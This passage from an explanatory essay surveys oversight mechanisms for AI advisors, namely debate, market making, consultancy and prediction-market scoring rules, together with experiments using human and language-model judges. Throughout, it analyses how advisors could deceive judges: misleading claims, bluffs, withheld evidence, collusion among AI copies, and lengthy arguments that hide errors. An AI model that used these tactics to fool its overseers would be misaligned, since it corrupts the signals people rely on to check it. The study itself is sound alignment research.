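Shah described the difference using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. He compared market making to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a limited checker can verify. He compared debate to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists expect it to be much larger.

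Hubinger answered that a single argument would be enough if the trader could quote the predictor. His judge accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the trader can state that number as the sum. For a longer list, it can add the predictor's answers for the two halves, and the judge checks the addition. If the predictor gets a one-number list wrong, the trader can show the right answer and move the forecast. Once the predictor is right about those lists, the same kind of correction makes it right about lists of two, then four, and eventually 1,024. The predictor then gives the correct total immediately, so the trader has nothing to correct.

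The judge in this proof has to trust the predictor on sums she can't check and ignore every other kind of argument. Shah thought this trust could break training, because early on the trader could quote a wrong answer and the judge would accept it. Wrong answers could also support each other, for example if the predictor derived 8 − 5 = 2 from 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 from 8 − 5 = 2. With much longer equations, the judge could check each step without noticing that both answers were wrong. Hubinger's list avoids such circles because every argument appeals to a shorter list, but a question about a wound dressing has no obvious equivalent of a shorter list.

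The judge may find it hard to ignore other arguments too. In another of Shah's examples, the trader says that it sampled two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and estimates a total of 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. If this claim moves the judge even slightly, the trader has a reason to make it. Hubinger expected that a later argument would usually reverse the effect, so the trader would eventually stop making such claims. Shah replied that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit in the transcript.

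Small errors also build up. A reader pointed out that on long lists the predictor has probably made a mistake somewhere, so training won't necessarily reward the correct total. If the predictor got each of the 1,023 additions right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right only 36% of the time.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) extends Hubinger's proof and shows that a version of market making could in theory answer any yes-or-no question that a computer program can always settle in finite time. In this version, arguments can contain pointers to texts too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes that the models are optimal and that the judge follows a set strategy and can consult the models during training. She couldn't verify the final answer herself, but she trusts it because she knows that the model is optimal. Debate's advantage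 in Shah's comparison also depends on optimal play. Hubinger notes that without this assumption, debate covers only the problems whose answers the judge can verify.

One reader objected that nobody can build machines that solve such hard problems efficiently, so a safety argument about optimal models may not apply to the models people train. Another thought it was still useful to know how optimal models would behave, as with learning algorithms that provably find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. The proof is of little help to the manager, because she can't know that her advisor is optimal, and even if it were, she has no set strategy that would make its answers trustworthy.

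### Honest opinions as a training signal

The number-summing example led Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, to ask in July 2020 how a judge should score debates. He argued that the obvious rule, in which the judge honestly picks the side that seems more likely to be right or, in market making, states an honest probability, gives the models a poor training signal. A good argument that doesn't change the judge's opinion earns nothing, so a debater gets no credit for gradually learning to argue better. Catching an opponent in a lie may also earn little, because when both sides argue badly, the lie is weak evidence about which answer is correct.

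In the summing debate, the models are supposed to learn to split the list in half. Early in training, the judge has no reason to believe either side's sums, so splitting the list doesn't persuade her and neither model learns to do it. Suppose instead that the first debater has become honest and the judge knows it. She now believes whatever it says and assumes the second debater's objections are probably false, so she has little reason to punish the first debater if it slips in an error. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wanted to see an argument for that.

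He considered a rule that the first debater to state a recognisable falsehood loses. But a debater could then give a total and leave the judge with nothing to check by refusing to break it down, since a breakdown would only invite attack.

Christiano's answer was that if the debaters have time left and neither challenges the other's claims, the judge should decide as if each claim could survive a challenge in a slightly shorter debate. If they disagree about a claim, they debate it, and she decides on that claim alone. OpenAI's debate experiments at the end of 2019 used a similar rule. Such a rule rewards debaters for statements they can defend, including ones that wouldn't have convinced the judge by themselves. Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is false early in training and only roughly true later. He said the open research question was basically how much she can infer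 from two answers that both sides could defend.

### Tests with language models

Cameron Holmes built a small demonstration of market making for a 2024 course on AI alignment. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, he showed that openly available language models could play the roles, but he had not yet implemented the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each run, the same model played both market maker and trader. As market maker, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. As trader, it wrote an argument intended to shift that probability as much as possible. The market maker then revised its judgment, and the cycle repeated until it had made ten judgments or the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared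 the accuracy of the first and final judgments on five sets of questions with known answers, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgment (ETHICS).

| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
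| GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was 20 points, for a mid-sized Qwen model on the justice questions, and the largest loss was 3.5 points. Results differed widely between models. Most of the Llama gain on TruthfulQA came from the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became less accurate on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments and still have room to improve.

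The experiment doesn't test Hubinger's main claim, about what the two models would learn from their losses. Gho and colleagues only prompted the models, so the trader never received a reward for moving a forecast. Their market maker gave its own opinion, whereas Hubinger's predictor forecasts the opinion of a separate judge, which the experiment didn't have. The researchers say they assumed both roles would act in good faith and did not explore deceptive traders, the main worry about rewarding changes of mind.

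They did test whether a model gives better answers after arguing with itself, but no control group reconsidered without the trader's arguments. Comparing the first judgment with the last therefore can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering again. The stopping rule is also loose. A market maker that went from 45% to 55% and back to 45% would count as settled, but Grace's buyer, if she acted on whichever answer seemed more likely, would have paid for two changes of mind.

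## Using a later, better-informed belief in place of the truth

Grace's scheme and market making both reward changes of mind in either direction. The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* pays for improvement instead, so a forecaster who makes a shared forecast worse loses money. Each forecaster in turn sees the current forecast and can replace it. When the outcome is known, each earns the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

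Suppose a hospital opens a market on the wound dressing at 50%. A statistician who has studied the supplier's data raises the forecast to 70%, a nurse who has used the dressing lowers it to 60%, and a chemist raises it to 90%. Under the log score, they earn the following:

| Forecaster | Change in forecast | Bits earned if the dressing works | Bits earned if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 50% to 70% | 0.485 | −0.737 |
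| Nurse | 70% to 60% | −0.222 | 0.415 |
| Chemist | 60% to 90% | 0.585 | −2.000 |
| Total | 50% to 90% | 0.848 | −2.322 |

As with any score gain, the intermediate scores cancel out when the gains are added up, so the hospital pays only for the overall improvement. At $1,000 a bit, it pays at most $1,000 in total however many forecasters take part, because even a correct forecast of 100% scores only one bit more than a forecast of 50%.

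A forecaster who speaks only once does best by being honest, because she can't change the score of the forecast she replaces, and the rest of her reward is an ordinary proper score.

### Speaking at once or waiting

Honesty is less certain when someone can speak twice. Suppose Alice forecasts, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice might withhold her evidence on her first turn so that Bob can't build on it, and then build on his evidence on her second.

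*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that when a trader should report her evidence depends on how it combines with other traders' evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a test result that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the market opens at 50%. Whoever reports first earns 0.278 bits on average, and the other earns only 0.182, because the second result partly repeats information already in the market price. Alice should therefore report first. Chen and Waggoner call such evidence *substitutes*, because each piece is worth less to someone who has the other.

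Pieces of evidence can also be *complements*, which are worth more together than separately. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an example similar to the earlier one with two random bits. Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the event occurs if the coins differ. Whoever announces their coin second earns the whole bit.

Chen and Waggoner prove that when pieces of evidence are substitutes in a strong sense that also covers partial disclosures, forecasters reveal all their evidence early in every equilibrium. When the pieces are complements in the same strong sense, forecasters wait as long as they can. Whether evidence counts as substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner show that, in general, a hospital can't count on finding a rule that gets everyone to speak right away.

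If Alice and Bob could state only probabilities, they would both say 50% and the forecast would never move, although between them they know the answer. So a settled forecast doesn't guarantee that the forecasters have pooled their evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that it does guarantee this when each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' given the truth. In that case, if each of ten forecasters has remaining evidence that would add at most 0.01 bits of information, all of it together would add at most 0.1 bits.

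They also show that the earlier link between score gain and entropy holds here. A rational forecaster's expected reward equals the expected fall in entropy for an outsider who sees only the public statements. Under Hanson's rule, unlike under an entropy reward, forecasters lose money when their confidence turns out to be misplaced.

Many sets of evidence are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. Alice may then do best to reveal only part of what she knows. She might also consider bluffing by posting a false forecast, hoping Bob will follow it and leave her a large error to correct. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that finding her best first move is a persuasion problem like the prosecutor's. If all the evidence is revealed by the end, Alice and Bob's combined earnings are fixed on average, so she maximises her own by minimising his. She therefore discloses whatever makes Bob's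 evidence improve the public forecast least.

Alice's best policy still works when she can't commit to it, unlike the prosecutor's. If Bob expects her to follow some other policy, he misreads her forecasts and makes worse ones himself, and she gains whatever he loses. She therefore has a reason to switch to the best policy whatever he expects. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that this policy is an equilibrium without commitment, up to an arbitrarily small error. They give fast algorithms for finding it in some cases, such as when Alice's evidence can take only a few values, but not for the general problem.

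### Scoring forecasts against the last one

Hanson's rule still needs to know whether the dressing works. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the forecast of the last participant, who has seen all the earlier forecasts. If that last forecast is *r*, someone who moves the market from *q* to *p* earns

*r* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

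This is what she would earn on average under Hanson's rule if the dressing had probability *r* of working. If the last participant says 90% in the earlier example, the statistician earns 0.363 bits, the nurse loses 0.159 and the chemist earns 0.327. Whether or not the dressing works, the total is 0.531 bits, the same as the entropy reward for a move from 50% to 90%.

The payment also gives forecasters a reason to mislead the last participant. In one of the paper's examples, a market opens at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence leads her to believe the probability is either 49% or 99%. The only other participant knows almost nothing. If her evidence points to 49% and she says so, she earns almost nothing. If she says 99% instead, the other participant believes her and also says about 99%, which earns her 0.92 bits.

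Hiding her report from the last participant would lead her to shift it towards the prior, because she would expect someone without her evidence to stay closer to the prior.

To limit a forecaster's influence on the last forecast, Srinivasan and colleagues put many others between her and the last participant, so that their evidence outweighs her report. If everyone's evidence is right 80% of the time, the paper's bound requires 21 later participants for her to expect the last forecast to average within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the bound requires 149. The others know which beliefs her evidence could have produced, so they wouldn't believe a slight exaggeration. A believable lie has to match a belief that different evidence would have produced, and with enough later participants, no such lie increases her expected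 reward.

After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. When it ends, the last *k* participants receive a flat fee, and everyone before them receives the payment above. For example, if *k* is 21 and the hospital wants to score about 30 forecasters, it would set the stopping probability at 1 in 51. When participants report, they don't know whether they will get the flat fee, so all of them have a reason to be honest.

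With *k* large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each participant does best by telling the truth if everyone else does. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Participants are rational, care only about their average pay and share a prior, and they all know this about each other.
- Different evidence leads to different beliefs, so later participants can work out what earlier ones saw.
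- Each participant's evidence is independent of everyone else's once the truth is given.
- Nobody's evidence is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong.

Uninformative equilibria are also possible. If everyone expects everyone else to say 70% regardless of the evidence, nobody gains by saying anything different. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that every scored participant except the first would then earn nothing, which makes this equilibrium unattractive.

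That is less reassuring if the participants are copies of one AI system that share their rewards. If they all say 99%, the first copy earns 0.92 bits for moving the forecast from 50%, and the group keeps it. Honest reports that moved the forecast to 90% or 10% would earn the group only 0.531 bits.

The paper describes two other dishonest equilibria. In the first, everyone could swap "yes" and "no" and earn the same as by being honest, though Srinivasan and colleagues think participants are very unlikely to coordinate on this. The second arises if the market scores each report against the one a fixed, even number of places later. Participants can then alternate between 0% and 100%, and each earns an infinite reward because her forecast contradicts the previous one and matches the one she is scored against. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

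The design is so far a theoretical one, and Srinivasan and colleagues call testing it the most important next step.

### Letting later messages correct earlier ones

The marginal value mechanism of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh applies a similar idea to advice about any decision. It uses many copies of the same AI, all with the same knowledge.

1. The first copy writes a message, and the judge notes what she would do if she had to decide now.
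2. Another copy can add a message, which might bear on the decision directly or change how she sees the earlier messages. She again notes her provisional choice.
3. This continues until a copy expects that anything it could add would earn less than staying silent.
4. Using everything she has read, the judge estimates how much each message improved her provisional choice. Each copy's reward is that improvement minus the cost of its message.

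If *xₙ* is her choice after *n* messages and *U* is her payoff, the reward for message *n* is

*Rₙ* = E(*U*(*xₙ*) − *U*(*xₙ*₋₁) | all messages) − cost of message *n*

For example, suppose the manager starts at 50% and wouldn't buy the dressing. The first message takes her to 90%, so she would buy. A second message reveals that the supporting trial lost half its patients, which brings her back to 50%. She now thinks buying would lose $10,000 on average. Ignoring costs, the first message therefore earns −$10,000 and the second earns $10,000. If she had rewarded the first message as soon as she read it, it would have earned $30,000.

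When the judge's choice is a forecast and her payoff is the log score, this reward equals the payment in a self-resolving market where *r* is her own final belief. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present the mechanism as extending market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts.

The mechanism also gives copies a reason to supply missing context, such as the hand-washing campaign in the earlier example. A copy that left out the campaign would lose reward once another copy mentioned it.

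Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no later copy can profitably add to, and the later copies stay silent. A message can meet this condition even if the judge would welcome some reply to it, as long as a further message would discredit that reply and would itself meet the condition. Among all the messages that meet it, the first copy sends the one the judge values most just after reading it. The judge therefore reads only one message, and only the threat of a reply deters the first copy from misleading her.

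### When the truth costs too much to defend

That threat can also suppress the truth. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexample, a judge chooses between two options and gains 1 if she picks the better one. She initially favours the wrong option. One low-cost message would correct her, a second low-cost message would wrongly convince her that the first was false, and a third would show her that the second was wrong but costs 100.

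No copy will send the third message, because it would cost 100 and improve the judge's choice by only 1. The second message goes unanswered, so it earns nearly 1 and the first earns about −1. The first copy can predict this loss, so it says nothing, and the judge picks the wrong option. If the third message cost less than 1, a copy would send it, the second message would lose money, and the first message, which is true, would stand unrefuted.

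The manager could easily face this problem. Suppose the dressing works and buying it would save $40,000. An advisor could tell her so, but a one-sentence objection that the trial's wards differed from hers might undermine the argument. If answering the objection required a $50,000 analysis of patient records, she would never get the true advice. A person might raise the same objection in good faith, but here an AI would raise it for the reward, even while knowing that the dressing works.

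Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the correct information. This guarantee would be useful where checking takes few resources. In their example, the guarantee would allow a loss of up to 100, but the judge loses only 1.

### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

Sometimes the information already exists, and the problem is getting someone to sell it. A buyer can't tell what it is worth until she has seen it, and then she no longer needs to pay. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model inspect the offers and choose which to buy for her. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let that model buy further information about the offers in the same way, down to a fixed depth.

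In their example, a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. In response to those offers, a third seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the third fact only to evaluate the first two and then discarded it, she would choose rice. In their protocol she keeps everything she bought and chooses the boiled legumes. They prove that her expected payoff under this protocol, calculated before she knows what sellers will offer, is at least as high as under any other protocol that doesn't use offers without paying for them.

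Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, add payments for evidence to Hanson's rule. Participants can submit a forecast, evidence or both. The market pays a certain amount per bit, called *β* here, and lowers *β* as good evidence accumulates. Someone who moves the forecast from *q* to *p* and lowers *β* from *β*₀ to *β*₁ earns *β*₁ log *p* − *β*₀ log *q* if the event happens, and the same with 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. If *p* is her true belief, her expected pay is

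*β*₀ × (information reward for moving from *q* to *p*) + (*β*₀ − *β*₁) × (entropy of *p*)

The first term rewards her for improving the forecast and the second for her evidence. Suppose the forecast is 50% and *β* is $1,000. A nurse submits a trial report that lowers *β* to $900 but doesn't change the forecast. She earns $100 whether or not the dressing works. At a forecast of 90%, the same report would earn her $15 if the dressing works and $332 if it doesn't, or $47 on average if the forecast is right. Evidence therefore pays most on average when the market is most uncertain, and someone who submits only evidence can't lose money. The hospital's total bill still can't exceed $1,000.

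Hossain and colleagues prove that, if the market will eventually learn the outcome, a participant does best by submitting all her evidence and her true belief. The proof considers each submission by itself, so it doesn't cover a participant who, like Alice, might hold evidence back for a later turn.

The market also needs a measure of how good the evidence is. For cases where the outcome will become known, Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a language model for its probabilities before and after reading each submission, and scoring the change with the information reward. They expect that irrelevant, repeated or false evidence will not change a competent model's probabilities. An invented trial would still count as good evidence if the model treated it as real.

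Adding up these changes also brings back the problem of detours. In the earlier example, an expert has two favourable trial reports, which each double the odds, and three unfavourable ones, which each halve them. If the expert submits all five together, the model moves from 50% to 33%, and the evidence scores 0.082 bits. If the expert submits them one at a time, alternating between favourable and unfavourable, the scores add up to 0.415 bits, about five times as much for the same evidence.

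### Letting the evidence decide the outcome

Hossain and colleagues let the submitted evidence decide the outcome for questions whose answers will never become known. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at some task. The evidence consists of test questions with answers, and each test question supports the models that get it right. When enough test questions have come in, the market calculates each model's share of correct answers and picks a winner by lottery, in which models with higher shares are more likely to win.

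The lottery limits what a participant can gain by withholding questions that her favourite model gets wrong. A higher setting, called the temperature, makes the lottery more random. Suppose the market collects 1,000 questions and one participant has 50 of them. At a temperature of 1, withholding some of hers can change a model's chance of winning a two-model contest by at most 2.5 percentage points, but a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly would beat one that answers 50% only 55% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the better model would win 88% of the time, but the limit on the effect of withholding rises to 25 percentage points.

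So a market that is hard to manipulate in this way picks its winner almost at random. Hossain and colleagues answer that whoever runs the market can ignore the winner and look at the models' shares of correct answers, since the payments should have brought in all the evidence.

Someone also has to reject fabricated or mistaken questions. The other participants are poor referees, because they want to approve only evidence that helps their own bets. Those who plan to trade later would rather approve nothing, since good evidence lowers the amount left to earn. Hossain and colleagues therefore have a language model accept or reject each submission and give its reasons. Anyone who disagrees can bid money for the right to challenge the decision. The model then reconsiders, and the challenger loses the money if the decision stands. Because the same model decides the appeal, any mistake it can't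 recognise when someone points it out will go uncorrected.

### The last judge, collusion and shared errors

All the designs that don't use the outcome need a final judge whose beliefs are better than the ones advisors could have given her by misleading her. In a self-resolving market, the last participant is supposed to be rational and to have seen plenty of independent evidence. That participant gets a flat fee, which doesn't penalise a careless forecast. In the marginal value mechanism, the final judge is the same person who read the persuasive message. If the manager can't follow the reply that exposes that message, she stays at 90% and the message still earns $30,000.

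The designs also differ in what advisors could gain by colluding. Under Hanson's rule, a group that includes all the forecasters can increase its total reward only by improving the final forecast, because the scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel out. In the marginal value mechanism, the group's total depends on how much the judge thinks her choice has improved, so the copies earn more in total if none of them mentions a flaw. In the example of the trial that lost half its patients, they would earn a total of $30,000 if they all kept quiet about the flaw and nothing if they revealed it.

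Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh respond by not fixing the number of copies in advance. Any group that kept quiet about the lost patients would then risk another copy joining and earning $10,000 by mentioning them. They say this should prevent collusion, and it might if each copy wants only its own reward, but it wouldn't deter copies that care about the group's total.

Errors that all the advisors share are harder to deal with, because nobody involved has any reason to correct them. Suppose ten advisors have read the same trial, which is right 80% of the time, and each treats the others' forecasts as independent evidence. Each multiplies the odds by four, so the forecast rises from even odds to about a million to one. If the dressing does nothing, the group loses about 19 bits under Hanson's rule. In a self-resolving market whose last participant made the same mistake, the group would gain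 almost a full bit.

The marginal value mechanism has this problem by design because all the copies know the same things. Even if it worked perfectly, the judge would reach only the conclusion that follows from what the AI knows, and no copy could correct an error in that knowledge. Hindsight feedback based on simulated outcomes also depends on the simulation being right. Markets can admit people with other sources of information. In an evidence market, for example, a nurse who had seen the dressing fail could submit her ward's records, though the language model would still decide whether to accept them.

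## Debate and consultancy with human judges

Most experiments with human judges use questions with known answers and record the judges' beliefs before and after the advice. Researchers can therefore calculate afterwards what reward an advisor would have received under each rule.

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues review 2022 experiments in which Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a short story and one or two turns of argument about it. The arguments didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, perhaps because the judges learned as much by skimming the story.

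### Arguing about a story the judge can't read

In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the experts could read. Each story was about 28,000 characters long, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The 19 participants, who included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, served as both judges and experts. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. A consultant had twice as much space. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

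Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided. To encourage accuracy, the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score:

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge could keep going until the debaters had revealed the story's full text. The penalty means she should stop when she expects another round to add too little information.

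A calibrated judge's expected log score rises by the expected fall in her entropy, so with a penalty of 0.05 bits per round, she should continue only if she expects another round to lower her entropy by more than that. At 50% confidence, this takes a round likely to move her about 13 percentage points up or down, and at 90%, about 7.5 points. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty because a judge at 90% would gain from continuing even if her confidence rose by only two points. But a calibrated judge has to allow for her confidence falling too, so the penalty discouraged her more than this reasoning suggests. Judges did often stop too early, though the researchers suspect that the effort of another round also discouraged them.

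| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Correct final answers | 84% | 74% |
| Average score after the charge | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Average score gain per round, in bits | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error of final beliefs | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant. The researchers added consultancy late in the project, when the mix of participants had changed, but the difference remained after they adjusted for who was judging. The calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. Above 90% confidence, judges were overconfident in both protocols. Below that, they were underconfident after debates and overconfident after consultancies.

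The average consultancy judge scored below −1, which is what she would have scored by saying 50% and stopping immediately. Yet she was right 74% of the time on questions where she had started with almost no idea of the answer. Suppose a judge ends every consultancy 90% confident and is right 74% of the time. Each mistake lowers her score by nearly three times as much as each correct answer raises it, so her average gain is only 0.02 bits. An entropy reward would give the consultant 0.53 bits each time.

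### Evidence that consultants kept back

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, and by the end of a session they had revealed 5.8% of it on average, compared with 3.5% in a debate. The deception therefore didn't come from withholding quotations in general.

Dishonest consultants could leave out the passages that mattered. Michael and colleagues examined every session that ended in a wrong verdict, and in 52% of the consultancies among them, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had a reason to quote that evidence, but the judge in a consultancy had to ask for it without knowing what it was or whether it existed.

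Participants discussed these failures and developed tactics. A judge could ask for the lines around a quotation, or for a random part of the story that the consultant hadn't covered. She could also describe how the other answer might be true and ask for evidence against it. If she instead asked for evidence supporting that answer, a dishonest consultant could say there was none.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Some sessions had several faults, and each protocol produced only about 25 wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer of these mistakes and better consultants to hide evidence more effectively. But they acknowledge that better debaters would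 also argue better for the wrong answer. The experiment therefore can't show how debate would work with much more capable advisors.

In earlier human debates at OpenAI, mostly about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could also hide a mistake by making an argument so long that neither side could say which step was wrong, even though both knew that the conclusion was false. This wasn't a significant problem in the story debates, where debaters could support their claims with quotations and judges could ask questions.

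*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as the advisors and again hid the text from the judges. Human judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. The accuracy advantage held at every confidence threshold the researchers set for counting a judge's verdict.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have little reason to hold a view about a story they have never seen, and in 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used subjects on which people disagree. To judge claims about COVID-19, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates on the research platform Prolific. The 121 claims came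 from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o with relevant sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds. Before and after these rounds, each judge said whether the claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

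| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The advantages differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. The published version of the paper adds claims about climate change, and Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, with the COVID-19 figure at the top of that range.

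Among mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence also rose more after consultancy (20 points) than after debate (about 10). Both groups of judges changed their answers more often after consultancy than after debate (38% compared with 24% among mainstream judges). A reward for shifting judges' beliefs could therefore have favoured consultancy, even though it left both groups less accurate than debate did.

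For calibration, Rahman and colleagues report average squared errors of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would get 0.25, but this comparison is rough because someone guessing between true and false might report her confidence as 0 or 50. The 896 sessions also came from the same 68 people, so they carry less information than 896 independent judgments would.

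The session counts for consultancy make it possible to calculate how often judges agreed with the consultant before and after hearing it:

| Agreement with the consultant | Consultant right: before | Consultant right: after | Consultant wrong: before | Consultant wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 63% | 86% | 36% | 71% |
| Sceptical judges | 61% | 82% | 42% | 53% |
| All judges | 62% | 84% | 39% | 63% |

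Rewarding consultants for judges' final agreement would have given correct consultants an advantage of about 21 points over incorrect ones. Rewarding the increase in agreement instead would have removed that advantage, since consultants gained about as much agreement when they were wrong as when they were right. Correct consultants persuaded 75% of the judges who initially disagreed with them, compared with 51% for incorrect consultants, but incorrect consultants had more judges to win over because most judges began with the right answer.

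### Gains from a single debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics on which people hold weaker views, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. They ran five experiments with 507 people from Prolific, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Each debate judge saw only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect their answer. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of at most 100 words a turn. It had no hidden text to work from, so its advantage was what it already knew. The researchers wrote the true and false statements and didn't have experts verify them.

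Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would be expected to rise to about 50% even if the judges had ignored the debate and guessed again at random. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

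Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions and 58.4% on the new ones. The reported p-value is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, so this result is not good evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit transfers. The paper also points out that accuracy after debate was nearly the same on original and new questions, but the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the difference could be large in either direction.

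Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. In the debate and group-discussion experiments combined, judges were right 61% of the time after reading the debate, and those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judges were that confident. Consultancy raised judges' confidence without improving their accuracy.

The researchers got the highest accuracy by combining judges' answers after the debate into votes weighted by confidence, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A developer who wanted to base a reward on the verdicts of several human judges might therefore do better to collect those verdicts separately.

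In all these consultancies, the advisor argued for the wrong answer about half the time. That helps researchers study true and false advice equally well, but the manager choosing a wound dressing probably knows that her advisor is usually right, and knowing this might make her less careful. Recchia and colleagues designed their studies to examine this problem. They showed non-experts in several fields an untrusted model's output, either alone or with a simple aid to checking it, such as the online research that raised people's confidence even in wrong answers.

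### What score gain would have paid

Michael and colleagues already had the data to reward their advisors by score gain. They knew the right answers and had the judge's probabilities from every turn, and their measure of information per round is the score gain divided by the number of rounds. Their leaderboard instead ranked debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's own answer.

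If advisors with assigned sides had been rewarded for score gain, a debater assigned the wrong answer would have got the most reward by losing, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer would have got the most by revealing that it was wrong. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, human judges chose the right answer 74% of the time when it argued for that answer and 87% of the time when it argued against it. The judges may have noticed that it was lying badly, or got it to supply good arguments for the other side. If their probabilities followed the same pattern as their choices, GPT-4 would have received more reward for defending a wrong answer badly than for defending the right one.

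Score gain makes more sense when the advisor chooses its own answer, as in open consultancy. Had the human experts chosen their own answers, it would have rewarded them for presenting the passage that settled the question and penalised them for hiding it. The marked quotations would also have prevented them from inventing passages, though not from misinterpreting real ones.

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues knew the answers too, but they would have needed to ask for probabilities instead of general confidence. The closest measure in the COVID-19 study counts confidence as positive when the judge is right and negative when she is wrong. For mainstream judges, it rose by 15.3 points after debate and fell by 12.6 after consultancy. For sceptics, it rose by 14.6 after debate and 6.9 after consultancy. As a reward, it would have favoured debate in both groups, but like the linear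 score, it would also reward an advisor for encouraging the judge to overstate her confidence.

These comparisons apply the rewards to advisors that weren't optimizing for them. In both studies, the researchers only prompted the models, so the results don't show how training on any of these rewards would have changed the advisors.

### Accepting claims on the strength of checks

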